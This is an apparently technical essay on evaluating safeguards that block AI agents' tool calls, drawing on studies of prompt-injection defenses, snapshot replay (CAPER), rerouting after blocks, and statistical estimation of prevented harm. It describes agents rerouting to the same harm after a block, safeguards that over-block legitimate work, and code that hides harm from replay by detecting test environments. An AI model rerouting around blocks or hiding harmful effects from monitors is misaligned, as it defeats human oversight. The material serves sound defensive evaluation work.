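A safeguard can look poor on single calls and still improve the final outcome. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied AttriGuard, a defense against instructions planted in material an agent reads, in *Influence Is Not Authority*. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still propose a call if outside text had less control over the agent. In a test on 24 constructed cases, it blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, so it showed no sign of telling them apart.

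The researchers then ran 14 other tasks to completion, five times each with AttriGuard and five times without. In the condition where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 4 to 43 percentage points. It is wide because each set of 70 runs covers only 14 tasks, and repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results.

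The agent's behavior after the blocks helps explain the result. AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorized action, and in 12 of those cases the agent still did what the user had asked. It also blocked 9 authorized proposals, and in all 9 cases the user never got the authorized outcome. The call-level figure, 13 justified blocks out of 22 (59%), doesn't capture this difference in outcomes.

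With conflicting text, the user got the authorized outcome in 38 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 47 of 70 with it, a difference that could be chance. With AttriGuard, the authorized outcome fell from 41 to 35 of 70 runs when there was no added text, and from 60 to 52 of 70 when the added text agreed with the user. No unauthorized outcome occurred in those two conditions, so AttriGuard had nothing to prevent. These drops may also be chance, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy AttriGuard, because most ordinary tasks contain no attack.

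Standard measures of task success can miss such losses. In 13 of the 420 runs across all conditions, the task passed the benchmark's check even though the user's authorized action had not taken effect. In another 5, the action took effect but the task failed the check. An evaluation of whole tasks therefore has to directly check the effect that matters.

In *OSGuard*, by contrast, good results on single actions brought little benefit over whole tasks. Its best safeguard classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but on 45 complete tasks with hidden hazards, it reduced the number an agent finished unsafely only from 17 to 15. The safeguard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another, but also halted a run that had previously succeeded. The benefit was small partly because safeguards did much worse on individual actions drawn from these tasks.

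Recovery after a block also varies between safeguards. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested agents in conversations that include adversarial users. When the Tool-Guard safeguard blocked something, 91.7% of runs still ended in the correct safe state, compared with 64.6% for a stricter checklist-based safeguard. The stricter safeguard interrupted 24.7% of benign runs and Tool-Guard only 2.6%, so they were blocking different work and the two shares are not directly comparable. Persistent refusal also made benign runs fail. In 101 benign runs the checklist safeguard never approved an authorized call, and 100 of those runs failed.

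### Recording gains and losses separately

Because a single run can gain safety and lose useful work, one score per run hides information. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, used categories that keep the two apart. AgentGuard gives a coding agent written rules drawn from past failures. It doesn't intercept calls, so it is not a safeguard in the sense used for blocked actions, but the same categories would work for one. The researchers ran 100 tasks, each containing one planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file, three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers then judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 guided runs:

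| Effect attributed to the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Safety loss only | 6 |
| Safety loss and legitimate work lost | 1 |

Safety improved in 129 runs and worsened in 7, a net gain of 122. Runs with abnormal behavior fell by a similar number, 127, from 207 to 80. The agreement is reassuring, although the same reviewers produced both figures and could tell which runs had used the rules. Legitimate work was lost in 55 runs, about 43% of the number in which safety improved.

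Such a table would show a harmful reroute as a safety gain that did not occur, and there is little evidence on how often agents make one. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on 400 scenarios involving tool calls. Checking each call before it ran lowered the rate of unsafe executions from 10.6% to 7.7%. When the agent also received feedback on a blocked call and could revise its plan, the rate was 7.1%, a further drop that could easily be due to chance. Agents revised their plans 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call.

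Finding no rerouting in 31 cases is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 11%. The agents in this test were also told what was wrong. An agent that gets a refusal without an explanation, or one following an attacker's instructions, may reroute more often.

### Net prevented harm in the example log

In the invented example log, the safeguard blocked 1,000 separate attempts, counting repeated calls as one attempt. (If agents repeated themselves as often as they did under LeanGuard's bare denials, the raw log would contain about 1,600 blocked calls.) Of the 1,000 blocked actions, 300 would have done harm and 700 would not. After 30 of the 300 harmful actions were blocked, the agent caused the same harm by another route. After 14 of the 700 harmless actions were blocked, it took a detour that did harm, such as replacing a safe command with a clumsy script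 that overwrote a file.

| Blocked actions (supposed) | Number | Harms if run | Harms after the block | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and no harm follows the block | 270 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Harmful, and the agent reroutes to the same harm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Harmless, and no harm follows the block | 686 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, and the agent takes a harmful detour | 14 | 0 | 14 | −14 |
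| All | 1,000 | 300 | 44 | 256 |

Net prevented harm is 300 − 44 = 256, because the 30 reroutes cancel the benefit of 30 correct blocks and the 14 detours are harms that the safeguard caused. Block precision is still 30%.

An analyst has to learn the two parts of this subtraction in different ways. If the agent caused the 44 harms through later actions that ran, they are already in the log, among the 198 harms from executed actions. The analyst can find them by checking whether a block came before each harm in the same attempt, or led the agent into the detour. Deciding whether a block led to the detour takes judgment, since the agent might have taken the same step without the block. Harm from inaction, such as an outage that follows a blocked repair, needs a separate search.

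With 44 harms after blocks, prevented harm in the example log is 1,000 × block precision − 44, which is positive only if block precision exceeds 4.4%. At a precision of 2%, the safeguard would have prevented 20 harms, but 44 would have occurred after its blocks, a net increase of 24 harms. Following agents after each block makes it possible to count the 44 harms but not to measure block precision.

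## Observing the outcome by dry run, snapshot or replay

An analyst can often work out what a blocked tool call would have done, because the result of many calls depends only on the call and the state of the system it acts on. A judge who detains a defendant, by contrast, can never find out what that person would have done if released. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a tool call as a function that turns one state of the agent's environment into the next, so a call C made in state S produces the state C(S). An analyst who has both C and S can compute C(S) on a copy of the system, even though the safeguard never let the call run on the live one. For example, a blocked command that would have emptied a folder of backups can be run on an exact copy of that folder to show the deletion.

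For such calls the analyst can observe Y(run), the harm if the action runs, instead of estimating it from other actions.

### Which tools allow it

| Kind of tool | Examples | How to see the effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a reliable preview | Database statements, infrastructure changes, file operations | Run the statement and cancel it, request a plan, or compare the file before and after | The system may change after the preview |
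| Can run in a copy | Shell commands, build scripts, data migrations | Run the command in a snapshot and record what it does | The copy may differ from the live system |
| Has an effect that depends on outsiders | Emails, payments, published data | No direct way | Nobody can replay the recipient |

A database transaction groups statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. An analyst can therefore open a transaction on a copy of the database, run the blocked deletion, count the missing rows and cancel the transaction to restore them. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform can print a plan of the servers and databases that a change would create, alter or destroy, without making the change. A file edit contains the new text, so an analyst can compare it with the old file to see what the edit would have changed.

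Shell commands are harder because their text may not show what they do. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to remove old build products and recompile. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" does, so the same command can delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and the repository's history in another. Some programs offer a dry-run option that lists planned changes, but the list includes only what the developer programmed it to show. Running the command in a copy of the environment also reveals side effects that the developer left out or hid.

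Replay can show only part of the outcome of an email or a payment. It can show that an email contained a password and was addressed to someone outside the company, but not whether the recipient would have misused the password. Yan notes that restoring a file system cannot unsend a web request, and suggests compensating actions, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started by mistake. These can limit the damage from an executed action, but they don't reveal what a blocked action would have done.

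### What to save at the moment of a block

A log entry with only the text of the call and the denial is rarely enough for a replay. By the next morning the database has new rows and somebody may have moved the folder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the state of the environment, the state of running processes and the history that the agent sees. For a blocked action, the analyst also needs enough information to repeat the call and judge its result. The safeguard should therefore save:

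- the exact call, with its arguments, working directory, permissions and tool versions
- the files, databases and settings that the call could read or change
- the running processes, open files and position in any sequence of random numbers
- the agent's history up to the block, with the model version and its settings, if the agent is to continue from there
- the context for judging harm, such as the user's request, whether the system was in live use and whether backups existed.

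Small projects can be saved quickly and with little storage. In the tests in *Shall We Approve?*, a snapshot typically took a third of a second and added about 400 bytes, because it stored only what had changed. Yan's prototype copied a whole 250 MB project, which added about 1.8 seconds to a command. A large production database needs storage with built-in snapshots, and even then an analyst may not be allowed to run a dangerous command on a copy of customer data. Snapshots can contain passwords and private records, so they need the same protection as the live system.

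### How CAPER observes effects before deciding

CAPER, which *Shall We Approve?* introduced in October 2026, runs every shell command in a restorable environment before deciding whether to allow it. It works in four steps:

1. **Snapshot.** The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. CAPER saves the container's state before each command.
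2. **Traced execution.** The command runs in the container while a tracing program records the processes it starts, the files it reads or changes and the connections it attempts. CAPER withholds the output from the agent.
3. **Effects report.** The raw trace is often tens of kilobytes long and mostly routine. CAPER reduces it to at most 8 kilobytes, keeping lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
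4. **Commit or rollback.** A language model compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, CAPER keeps the new state and releases the output, so the command has run exactly once. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

Unlike a Codex denial, a CAPER block leaves a record of what the command did inside the container.

To test CAPER, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each, the user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying the project with a particular tool, and the tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request never mentions. The harmful code is in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool is harmless, so blocking it is always a mistake. The researchers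 ran all 204 tools to confirm the labels.

With no approver, 73 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then gave the same approver model the full conversation and varied the evidence about effects:

| Evidence about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 102 (17.6%) | 63 of 102 (61.8%) |
| Effects predicted by a model | 4 of 102 (3.9%) | 63 of 102 (61.8%) |
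| Effects observed by running the command | 8 of 102 (7.8%) | 1 of 102 (1.0%) |

Because each task ran only once per condition, chance could explain the difference between 4 and 8 harmful outcomes, but not the difference between 63 and 1 false blocks. Predictions made the approver better at stopping harm but no better at recognizing harmless commands.

The predicting model could read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, but not compiled programs. Given the model's predictions, the approver blocked all 24 safe twins that used a compiled program. It also blocked 12 of the 26 that used a readable script, so unreadable code explains only some of the mistaken blocks. The researchers' explanation is that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain.

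The same test shows that the text of a command can reveal little about whether it is harmful. Claude Code's auto mode, running with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked the harmful command in 4 dangerous tasks and its harmless counterpart in 4 safe twins, so its blocks did not distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones in this test.

Observed effects also have to be reported in enough detail. Removing the changed lines from CAPER's reports increased harmful overwrites from 3 to 10, because the reports then showed an overwrite only as a change in file size.

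### Using a model's guess as an outcome label

An analyst without snapshots might ask a model what each blocked action would have done and use the answer as Y(run). CAPER's results suggest that this could greatly overstate block precision. Suppose 300 of 1,000 blocked actions would have caused harm. A labeler that marks all 300 as harmful, along with 61.8% of the 700 harmless actions, would count 733 harmful actions, so block precision would appear to be 73% instead of 30%. At CAPER's false-block rate of 1.0%, the labeler would count 307, and apparent precision would be 31%.

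The 61.8% comes from tasks designed to hide harm, and from an approver deciding whether to take a risk, which calls for more caution than making a best guess. For both reasons, it is not a general error rate for labels. But a safeguard's blocks are also predictions of harm, so if a second model finds the same commands suspicious for the same reasons, its agreement adds little evidence about what those commands would have done.

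In other settings, models miss harm instead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models predict the risks of actions in recorded agent sessions. Some models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, which is possible when most actions are harmless. Several also missed more risks when they had to predict further ahead.

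A predictive safeguard can have a good safety record even when its predictions are wrong. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, real predictions gave an average safety score of 85.1 out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score doesn't show that the predictions would make good outcome labels.

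An analyst can replay some of the blocked actions, compare the model's guesses with the observed results, and use the errors to correct its guesses for similar actions. The correction may not hold for emails or payments, for which there are no observed results.

### A state change is not yet a harm

Replay shows what changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was harmful. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process, and stored the models' tool calls. They then replayed 16,822 cases in a mock organization with invented job candidates, employees and files, starting each from a fresh copy. The calls changed something in 74.4% of cases.

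The model's calls changed the organization's records most often when it acted defensively, for example by reporting the request to the compliance department. They did so in 669 of the 685 cases (97.7%) that a model judge classified as defensive. An analyst who counted every change as harm would count nearly all of these protective actions as harmful.

A replay that shows no change can also mislead. In one case, a model tried to exclude applicants from public schools and low-income areas, but the replay excluded nobody because the model's search terms didn't match the fields in the mock database. The same call could have excluded many people from a real database. Bonás and colleagues also warn that some simulated tools recorded an attempted action without checking that its target existed, so the counts don't measure how often the calls would succeed in a real organization.

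The same change can be harmful in one place and routine in another. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of resetting a database, which is normal during development and catastrophic in production. A replay of the reset looks the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know which system the agent was working on.

Written rules help make such judgments consistent, but the rules can be wrong. *CAPER* used *SABER* as a second test and found false positives in *SABER*'s automatic labels. One rule counted the removal of expired rows as destruction of a data store. Correcting the rules lowered the measured share of tasks ending in harm without an approver from 22.9% to 19.7%. An analyst should write the rules before seeing the replay results and have a person check a sample of the labels.

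Some changes do harm only later. In Anthropic's billing incident, a replay would have shown the new administrative role immediately, but not whether anybody would misuse it.

### Replaying the rest of the task

Replaying a single call shows the outcome of that call. To find out how the task would end, the analyst also has to let the agent continue, because a correct assessment of one step does not determine the final outcome. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with results from running each proposed action in a separate copy. This made the feedback on each step correct, but the agent still broke rules later in the task, and its safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with predictions.

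In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how one action affects the rest of a task. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and inventory in a simulated online retailer. To study a failed run, the researchers restored the state before a chosen step by repeating every earlier action, and checked that each result matched the recording byte for byte. They then substituted a different action and let the same agent continue from there five times. As a control, they also did this five times with the agent's original action. The effect of the substitution is the difference between the two success rates.

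The control is necessary because agents behave partly at random and sometimes succeed on a second attempt. In failed runs restored at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time after the original action was repeated. Without the control, an intervention that did nothing would appear to have caused those successes.

For a blocked action, the original event is the denial, so the comparison has two parts:

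- Restore the state, run the blocked action and let the agent continue.
- Restore the state, return the original denial and let the agent continue.

The safeguard stays on for the rest of the task in both, so that only this block differs. The estimated effect is:

share of continuations with harm after running − share of continuations with harm after the denial

In an invented case, harm follows in three of five continuations when the action runs and in one of five when it is denied. The estimate is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 prevented harms. It is a fraction because behavior is random, so each choice has a probability of harm instead of a fixed outcome. Five continuations per choice are far too few to judge one block, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.95. Averaging over several hundred blocks cancels most of this noise.

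*ReplayRCA* also shows that counting interventions can overstate how many failures they prevent, even when every intervention is warranted. In a second experiment, a supervising model watched the agent and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure, but its interventions raised the success rate by only 30.6 percentage points, equivalent to rescuing about 19 runs. The supervisor chose a replacement action instead of just blocking, and the researchers measured task success, not harm, so the figure does not directly estimate how much harm a blocking safeguard prevents.

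A single continuation can easily give the wrong answer. Before the main experiments, Canale and Soulis restored 65 successful runs, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue five times. In 24 of them, the agent failed at least twice. Of 78 runs in which the agent had failed consistently, 16 now succeeded at least twice. The researchers excluded these unstable runs, which makes sense for a benchmark. Excluding them from an estimate of prevented harm would bias the total, because a block in an unstable run may still have prevented harm.

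The test of this method was limited to small models and a simulated retailer built so that the same action always gave the same result. Companies also change the models they serve over the internet, so an agent that continues a month later may not behave like the one the safeguard blocked.

### When the copy differs from the live system

A snapshot can look complete and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the next actions, so a language model's randomness could not affect the results. The copies restored from each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

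The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The final task grade was the same in every case, so such a mismatch doesn't always change the outcome, but an analyst can't assume that it won't.

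The analyst can test the accuracy of replay on executed actions, because the log records their real results. The test is to replay a sample of them and measure how often the copy gives the same result. If replay reproduces only 160 of the 198 harms in the invented example log, it probably also misses some harm among blocked actions. For this test, the safeguard has to save snapshots before some executed actions as well as before blocked ones.

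Cutting off the network also makes the copy behave differently from the live system. A command that first downloads a package may stop with an error in the copy, although on the live system it would have gone on to delete something. CAPER's report lists the attempted connection, but not what the remote server would have sent back or done. Routing such requests to a stand-in server lets more commands finish, but the results then depend on invented replies.

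Some code also behaves differently at another time or when it detects a test environment. An attacker could use this to hide harm from a replay, or could split the harm across several commands that each look harmless. Neither test set used for CAPER includes an attacker who uses either tactic. The one false block in 102 and the eight harmful outcomes therefore apply to tools whose harmful behavior is visible when they run.

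### What replay settles in the example log

In the invented example log, suppose that the safeguard saved the state at every block and that replay gives a clear answer for 600 of the 1,000 blocked actions:

| Blocked actions | Number | Harmful if run | Harmless if run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by replay | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Still open | 400 | unknown | unknown |

Block precision among the settled actions is 240 / 600, or 40%. If the same rate held for the open actions, another 160 would have caused harm, for a total of 400.

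But the 400 are probably not a random sample. The settled actions are mostly file operations, database statements and shell commands. The open ones include emails, payments and uploads, whose effects depend on other people, and commands that gave different results in repeated replays. An upload of secrets may be more likely to do harm than a typical file deletion, but many blocked uploads may be routine.

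Either possibility changes the total considerably. If 15% of the open actions were harmful, the total would be 300, the number assumed earlier when counting harm after blocks. If 75% were harmful, it would be 540. The replay results are the same in both cases, so the harm rate among the 400 open actions has to be estimated from other evidence or bounded.

The share of blocked actions whose outcomes stay unknown also depends on which actions the safeguard reviews. The Codex reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Running those requests on a copy of the disk can show what edits outside the sandbox would have done, but the outcomes of many network requests would stay unknown. A safeguard that reviews every command inside a project folder would leave far fewer outcomes unknown, even if both safeguards saved equally good snapshots.

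## Checking whether comparable actions were ever executed

After replay, 400 of the 1,000 blocked actions in the invented example log still have no outcome. Before estimating their harm rate from executed actions of the same kind, the analyst should count how many such actions there are, since there may be none. This count is a check of positivity, the condition that every kind of action has some chance of being executed.

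To estimate prevented harm, the analyst needs executed counterparts for each kind of blocked action. Executed actions don't need blocked counterparts, so the analyst can ignore routine file reads that no safeguard would ever stop.

### Counting by kind of action

The simplest check is a table. In the example log, the 400 open actions fall into five kinds (and, to keep the arithmetic simple, none of the 600 actions settled by replay belongs to any of them):

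| Kind of action | Blocked | Executed | Share executed | Harms among executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an outside address | 130 | 6,370 | 98% | 13 |
| Script that calls an outside service | 50 | 950 | 95% | 19 |
| Upload to an unfamiliar server, no secrets | 110 | 330 | 75% | 10 |
| Payment to a new recipient | 30 | 3 | 9% | 1 |
| Upload of secrets to an outside server | 80 | 0 | 0% | none to count |

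The first three kinds cover 290 blocked actions and have many executed counterparts. The payments have only three executed counterparts, one of which caused harm, and that is compatible with a true harm rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The uploads of secrets have no executed counterparts.

An empty or nearly empty row is an obvious warning sign, but a row with many executed actions can also hide a gap. For example, 25 of the 110 blocked uploads without secrets might contain customer records, while none of the 330 executed ones do. The analyst will miss such gaps if the kinds of action are too broad, but kinds that are too narrow leave many rows empty by chance.

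The kinds of action also have to reflect the safeguard's reasons for blocking. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, auto mode blocks force-pushes by default but can allow one if the user has named the branch. A simple count would include all executed force-pushes in the log, but users may have specifically requested most of them, and requested force-pushes are a poor guide to unrequested ones.

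A row can be empty because of a rule or by chance. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke don't get clot-dissolving drugs. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that a study of such a treatment has to watch for patients who could never have received it. More data can't fill a gap that a rule created. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) illustrates a gap that arises by chance, using an invented sample in which all 15 people in one group took a treatment. If each person had a 1% chance of not taking it, there would still be an 86% chance that all 15 took it.

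None of the 80 attempted uploads of secrets ran, which is compatible with any chance of execution up to about 4%. These data are therefore not enough to tell whether a rule blocks all such uploads or the safeguard occasionally allows one. The analyst has to read the safeguard's rules to find out.

### Estimating each action's chance of execution

Real logs contain too many features for one table, so the analyst can instead fit a model that predicts, from the logged features, whether an action ran. The log contains the decision for every action, so selective labels don't affect this model, and the analyst can test its predictions in the usual way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses such a model on calls to a child-abuse hotline, and treats a case as practically unobservable if the estimated chance of observing its outcome is below 5%.

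That paper then accepts the human decision as the outcome for those cases, assuming that experts who consistently agree are probably right. This would be a mistake for an automated safeguard, because a fixed rule always gives the same result for the same action, so its consistency isn't evidence that the blocked actions were harmful.

Karim (2026), in *Three Routes to One Answer*, recommends reporting the distribution of estimated chances in each group, the share of cases outside a range chosen in advance, and any limit placed on extreme values, with the reason for it. In a study of 1,566 smokers, the estimated chance of quitting ran from 4.4% to 75.9%, and the estimates for those who quit overlapped well with the estimates for those who didn't. In a dataset on job training, the two groups' estimates barely overlapped, and restricting the analysis to the range they shared discarded 84–89%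 of the sample. In a log of agent actions, the warning sign is a cluster of blocked actions whose estimated chances of execution are close to zero.

Overlap between blocked and executed actions in the plot is reassuring but not conclusive, since one number per action can't show that every combination of features occurs in both groups. A lack of overlap can also mislead, because a model that fits the data too closely will produce estimated chances near zero even when comparable actions were executed.

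Researchers often skip this check. Of the 79 studies reviewed in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, only 20 reported checking for violations of positivity, and 54 never mentioned it.

### Hidden reasons or missing comparisons

Estimating the harm of blocked actions from executed ones requires both positivity (actions with any given logged features have some chance of being executed) and missing at random (blocked and executed actions with the same logged features are equally risky). Safeguards that satisfy one condition tend to violate the other.

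An automated safeguard's decisions can depend entirely on inputs that an analyst can record. When Claude Code sends a request to its own classifier, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, but before a command that could discard unsaved work, it adds a summary of what would be lost. An analyst who has saved all of this has everything that could have influenced the verdict, so the outcomes of blocked actions are missing at random given those inputs. But if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, no executed action has exactly the same inputs as a blocked one. The most similar executed actions differ in some way, and the difference is probably large for the most dangerous actions.

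Human approvers create the opposite problem. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, 910 approved a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and 143 rejected it. If approvers disagree like this in real work, the log will contain executed versions of many dangerous actions. But approvers also base their decisions on information that nobody records. Medicine has the same difficulty with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that whether a patient's recovery is ever observed depends on doctors' predictions, and perhaps on bedside factors missing from the data.

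An invented set of 100 database deletions shows how much a hidden reason can matter. The approvers know which databases are disposable copies:

| Database | Executed | Harmful | Blocked | Harmful if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable copy | 55 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Live | 2 | 2 | 38 | 38 |
| All | 57 | 2 | 43 | 38 |

If the log doesn't record whether a database was live, positivity appears to hold easily, with 57 executed deletions and 43 blocked ones. But applying the executed harm rate to the blocked deletions gives 43 × 2/57, or about 1.5 harmful ones, when the true number is 38. If the log does record it, the estimate is exactly right, but it depends on two deletions that should never have run. Had the approvers been slightly more careful and blocked those two, there would be no executed deletions of live databases to compare with the blocked ones. Recording more of the approvers' reasons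 therefore makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy.

### What goes wrong without the check

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard way to correct for selection. If an action had a chance e of being executed, each executed action of that kind stands for 1/e actions, of which (1 − e)/e were blocked. Assuming no harm follows a block, the estimate is:

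prevented harm = sum of (1 − e)/e over all executed actions that caused harm

An executed action that had a 98% chance of execution adds about 0.02 prevented harms to the estimate if it caused harm. One that had only a 1% chance represents 100 actions, itself and 99 blocked ones, so it adds 99 prevented harms if it caused harm and none if it didn't. The outcome of a single action can therefore determine the result.

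In the example log, the formula gives 0.3 harmful actions among the blocked emails, 1.0 among the scripts, 3.3 among the uploads without secrets and 10 among the payments. The total is 14.6, and more than two-thirds of it comes from one bad payment.

The 80 uploads of secrets add nothing to the estimate because no comparable action was ever executed, so the formula in effect treats all 80 as harmless. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error from actions that never run equals their expected outcome. This error is a bias, so neither a longer log nor smaller weights will remove it.

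Analysts often cap the weights to reduce noise. Karim's analysis caps them at 40, which would reduce the 99 prevented harms in the earlier case to 39. The cap makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate's size then depends on the cap. Analysts also commonly drop every action with a low chance of execution. In the example log, this removes the 30 payments and the 80 uploads of secrets, which the safeguard was most likely to block. The estimate for the remaining 290 actions is about 5 harmful ones, which makes the safeguard look almost useless.

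A flexible prediction model has a different weakness: it gives a prediction for every action, without any warning when no comparable action was executed. A model trained on the executed actions might assign uploads of secrets the 3% risk of other uploads, because its training data include no upload of a secret. That prediction would look the same as one based on thousands of cases. Zivich and colleagues found that a software setting can even affect whether the calculation gives an answer at all. In their invented sample, a random forest, which is a common prediction model, gave results close to those of a simple regression when each of its final groups had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, the calculation could fail with a division by zero.

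A more sophisticated method is unlikely to help. In a simulation for *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026), almost every method performed poorly when overlap was low, even with a correctly specified model.

### Restricting the claim or stating an assumption

The safest response is to trim the same actions as before, but limit the claim to those that remain and tell the reader what was left out. The analyst can report that, if missing at random holds, about 5 of the 290 blocked actions with good comparisons would have caused harm, and that the log supports no estimate for the other 110. Adding the 600 actions settled by replay gives about 245 harmful actions among 890.

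*An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) lists other remedies, including dropping the variables that cause the gap. Dropping variables is risky. In the database example, deleting the column that separates live databases from copies would restore overlap but reduce the estimate from 38 to 1.5.

An analyst who wants to cover the remaining actions can extrapolate, as long as the assumption is explicit. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the average outcome changes gradually as the features change. The analyst chooses a measure of distance between cases and a constant L, the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of distance. Every case with comparisons then limits the outcome of a case without them:

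known rate − L × distance ≤ unknown rate ≤ known rate + L × distance

The tightest of these limits give the bounds. Suppose an upload of secrets is one unit away from other uploads, which have a harm rate of 3%. If L is 20 percentage points, the harm rate for uploads of secrets lies between 0 and 23%, so at most 18 of the 80 were harmful. If L is 50 points, the maximum is 42. At 97 points or more, the assumption no longer narrows the worst-case range of 0 to 80.

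The result depends heavily on L, and the data can show only that L is too small. In a test on a standard dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1, Khan and colleagues found that samples of 10,000 always contradicted L = 1 and usually contradicted L = 2, but never values of 3 or more. At L = 5, a difference of 0.2 in one feature allows the expected outcome to go from 0 to 1, so the assumption does little to limit how much outcomes can differ between cases that aren't very similar.

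It is plausible that harm changes smoothly with features such as the size of a payment or the number of files in an upload. This assumption is hard to defend for secrets, since adding one password to a harmless file can turn an upload into a serious leak.

### Borrowing outcomes from sessions without the block

The analyst can also look for cases where the same kinds of action ran. In August 2026, shortly before auto mode became the default, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts and most safety checks. Someone with access to these sessions could run the safeguard on the recorded actions, select the ones it would have blocked, and count how many caused harm. This could show what happened even after uploads of secrets.

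Outcomes from bypass sessions may not carry over to auto mode. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation tells users to choose bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent can't cause damage. A deletion that would be a disaster on a company server may destroy nothing of value in a container, so harm rates from bypass sessions could be far too low for auto mode. But some people ignore this advice. Anthropic reports that frequent prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto toward bypassing checks entirely. People who turn off safety checks on live systems may also take other risks, which would raise the harm rate.

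Bypass sessions have gaps too, because a user's or company's own deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still asks before certain dangerous deletions unless the user has turned that prompt off.

We can test whether the two settings are similar by comparing actions that the safeguard would allow in both. In the example log, allowed uploads without secrets had a harm rate of 3%. If similar uploads that the safeguard would have allowed had a rate of 1% in bypass sessions, those sessions are probably less dangerous, and their harm rate for uploads of secrets probably underestimates the rate for blocked ones. Matching rates would be encouraging, but wouldn't prove that the rates also match for the kinds of actions the safeguard blocks.

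An earlier version of the same safeguard may be a better source, because the users and tasks are more alike. For example, in version 2.1.257, Claude Code began blocking by default requests for credentials from a cloud server's internal metadata address. Logs from earlier versions may contain such requests that ran.

### Retraining on executed actions

Many companies retrain their models on recent data, but this doesn't solve the problem if a safeguard learns only from the outcomes of actions it allowed. The kinds of actions it always blocks never enter its training data, so retraining provides no evidence for treating them differently.

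*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated a lender whose first model was trained on data with no successful borrowers from one group. The lender rejected nearly everyone in that group, and retraining the model did not correct this. In one setting, the lender approved 0.4% of the group's applications, compared with 65.5% when the initial data had no such gap. The lender was also unlikely to notice the problem, because it could observe repayment only for approved applicants. The model scored 0.799 on those applicants and 0.679 on all applicants, using a standard measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

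*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example of how wrong a model can become when it is retrained only on the outcomes it allowed. Adapted to a safeguard, the example has 100 harmless actions, 10 of type A and 90 of type B, and the safeguard allows only type A. When it is retrained on those 10 outcomes, it learns that type A is a strong sign of safety and keeps blocking the other 90 actions. With all 100 outcomes, it would have learned that the type makes no difference. After one round of retraining, its mathematical distance from the correct model is the largest that the example permits.

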